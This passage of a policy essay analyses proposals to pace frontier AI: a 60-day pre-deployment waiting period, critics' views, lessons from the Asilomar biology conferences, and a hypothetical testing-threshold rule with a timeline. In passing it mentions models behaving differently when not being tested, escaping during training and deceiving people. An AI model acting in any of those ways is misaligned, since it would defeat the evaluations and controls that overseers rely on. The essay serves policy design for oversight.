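The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The other figures for waits come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the estimate for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The AI Futures Project published the last two, and Gould and Bostock used its model, so the estimates do not independently confirm one another. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

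The total delay can exceed 60 days because each new model has to wait in turn. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay remains small because researchers keep working with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the one still waiting.

A two-month delay helps a 12-month rule change only if AI would otherwise have automated its own research in the last two months before the rule took effect. If AI would have done so seven months after the regulator began work, the delay moves that to nine months, and the rule is still three months late.

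The same wait is much more useful to a regulator that can act before it ends. If testers finish in two weeks, about as long as METR needs, officials have more than six weeks left of a 60-day wait to set conditions before the company uses the model to develop its successor. An agency that already has the legal power to set conditions could do so in that time, but Congress could not pass a law that quickly. The case for Amodei's proposal therefore depends heavily on the "qualified agency" he would put in charge.

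### Capture, or too little?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. In remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell one family of models, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot.

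The point about fixed costs is sound for audits and risk assessments, if the law applies them to small firms. It is much weaker for the waiting period, which falls hardest on the company with the best model because it gives up part of its lead. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would not have to wait. Exempting every small firm would also be a problem, because a small firm can customise a powerful downloadable model and remove its safeguards. Exemptions should depend on the model's capabilities rather than the company's size.

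Sacks has a stronger case if the concern is who drafts the rules. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The biologists at Asilomar wrote workable safety rules for themselves, but they chose which subjects to leave out.

Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not remove the danger and the driver has to stop. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much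 better state, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. The blog post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) also argues for pressing on. It adds that progress depends on heavy investment, and that a pause would scare investors away and the field might not recover for a long time. Biology research did resume after the halts of 1974 and 2014, but it relied mostly on public grants, so those cases are weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause in AI.

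The disagreement is largely about how long it will take people to learn to control much more capable systems. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. By every published estimate, his own waiting period would provide less than a year. The cap on computing power might provide a full year, but Larsen and Dean think even that would most likely be too little and should be used to prepare something more durable. If they or Lifland are right, a 60-day wait is useful mainly as practice for a longer one.

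### What carries over from biology

AI has no dominant public funder that could impose rules through its grants, as NIH did, and rivalry is stronger than it was among biologists in 1974. The biologists competed for discoveries, but they lost little from their short, narrow pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground. Competition law makes it harder for them to agree among themselves, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

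Countries also risk falling behind if they regulate AI first. Lifland and colleagues argue that American rules would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less to steal. That could reduce the disadvantage to the United States of acting first but cannot eliminate it, since Chinese developers also do their own research.

Some AI models resemble gene drives more than bacteria in a laboratory, because they can spread beyond their developers' control. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy and alter the model. Burkina Faso's government could order the destruction of Target Malaria's mosquitoes, but no government can find and delete every copy of a file, so rules for downloadable models have to work before release.

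Other differences could shorten the lag for AI. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so inspectors would have few places to visit. Evidence is also much easier to get than it was for gain-of-function research, because testers can run a copy of a model through a thousand exercises in a few days. Such tests carry some danger, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and a model may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

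### Why the 2017 Asilomar principles did not become rules

AI researchers have already tried to repeat Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, held an invitation-only conference at the same centre in California. The conference produced 23 principles for AI. Thousands of people and organisations later signed them, and California's legislature endorsed them in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

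Blue and Hogan criticise the 2017 principles as voluntary, vague and sometimes inconsistent. For instance, one principle calls for a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers without explaining what that means. The 1975 statement was specific enough for NIH's committee to adopt it the next day. No agency could have adopted the 2017 principles that way, and no agency with comparable power was ready to act on them.

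The participants' incentives were different too. The biologists of 1975 had paused their experiments and needed an agreement before they could resume, whereas nobody had paused AI research in 2017. The institute did not call for a pause until March 2023, six years after the conference, when it published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. By then companies were competing to sell the technology, and the laboratories carried on despite the letter's more than 30,000 signatures.

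Paul Berg warned in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late". Many of the original organisers had also met in 2000 to reconsider their method, and participants concluded that it no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest. The organisers of the 2017 conference therefore applied the method to an industry after the people who devised it had come to doubt that it worked in commercial settings.

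Blue and Hogan also accuse the institute of drawing attention away from the harm AI already does and toward speculative dangers. The break-ins of 2026 make loss of control look less speculative than it did when they wrote. Their complaint about vagueness has held up better, because none of the 23 principles specified how to isolate a test.

### A rule followed through a sudden jump

Several of these mechanisms could work together in a hypothetical American rule. Its first step comes from *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post that proposes a mandatory testing period before a company uses a new model internally.

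- **Body.** Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, the power and money to test every frontier model.
- **Threshold.** A developer files a digital fingerprint of each new model with the centre and may then use the model only for safety tests. Within 30 days the centre runs it through 100 hacking exercises on an isolated network. If it solves fewer than 40, the developer may use it freely. If it solves 40 or more, the restriction stays until inspectors confirm that the developer has put a list of safeguards in place.
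- **Review date.** Every 1 January and 1 July the centre must publish an updated set of exercises and a new threshold.
- **Default.** If the centre misses a review date, the threshold falls by 10 until it finishes.

The best model solves 20 exercises when the rule takes effect, and scores have been rising by about 10 every six months. Everyone expects a model to reach the threshold in about a year.

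| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The rule takes effect with a threshold of 40 |
| 1 March | A developer files a new model |
| 10 March | The centre finds that the model solves 55 exercises, so the restriction stays |
| 31 March | Inspectors confirm the safeguards, and the developer begins to use the model |
| 1 July | The centre misses its review because its experts disagree about harder exercises, and the threshold falls to 30 |
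| 15 August | The centre publishes the harder exercises and a new threshold |

Recognition takes nine days. The decision takes no time, because Congress and the centre made it before the model existed. Implementation takes another 21 days, during which the developer cannot use the model to build its successor. A regulator that had to write a new rule after the jump would need 12 months, and AI would advance about sevenfold in that time.

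Revising the exercises is slower. When a model solves 55 of 100 exercises, the set will soon be too easy, but the centre needs five and a half months from the filing date to replace it. At METR's doubling time, AI advances about 2.4-fold over that period, somewhat more than the one doubling the rough standard allows.

Between 1 July and 15 August, the default affects another developer, whose model solves 33 exercises. The developer could use the model without the safeguards in June but must now install them, although the model has not changed. It will complain, with some reason, but its quickest route to relief is to press the centre to finish the review. In the EU, companies got a postponement because the standards were late, whereas under this default the companies with the most influence over the regulator want it to finish on time. Congress would have to limit the number of automatic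 cuts, because otherwise the centre could keep tightening the rule indefinitely by doing nothing.

The rule would still miss a model that is poor at hacking but very good at deceiving people, until an incident report or a curious tester brought the problem to the next review. It also would not stop a model from escaping during training, before the developer had filed anything, so the duty to isolate the computers would have to begin when training does. And if a foreign developer published the weights of an equally capable model in April, the American safeguards would not cover it.
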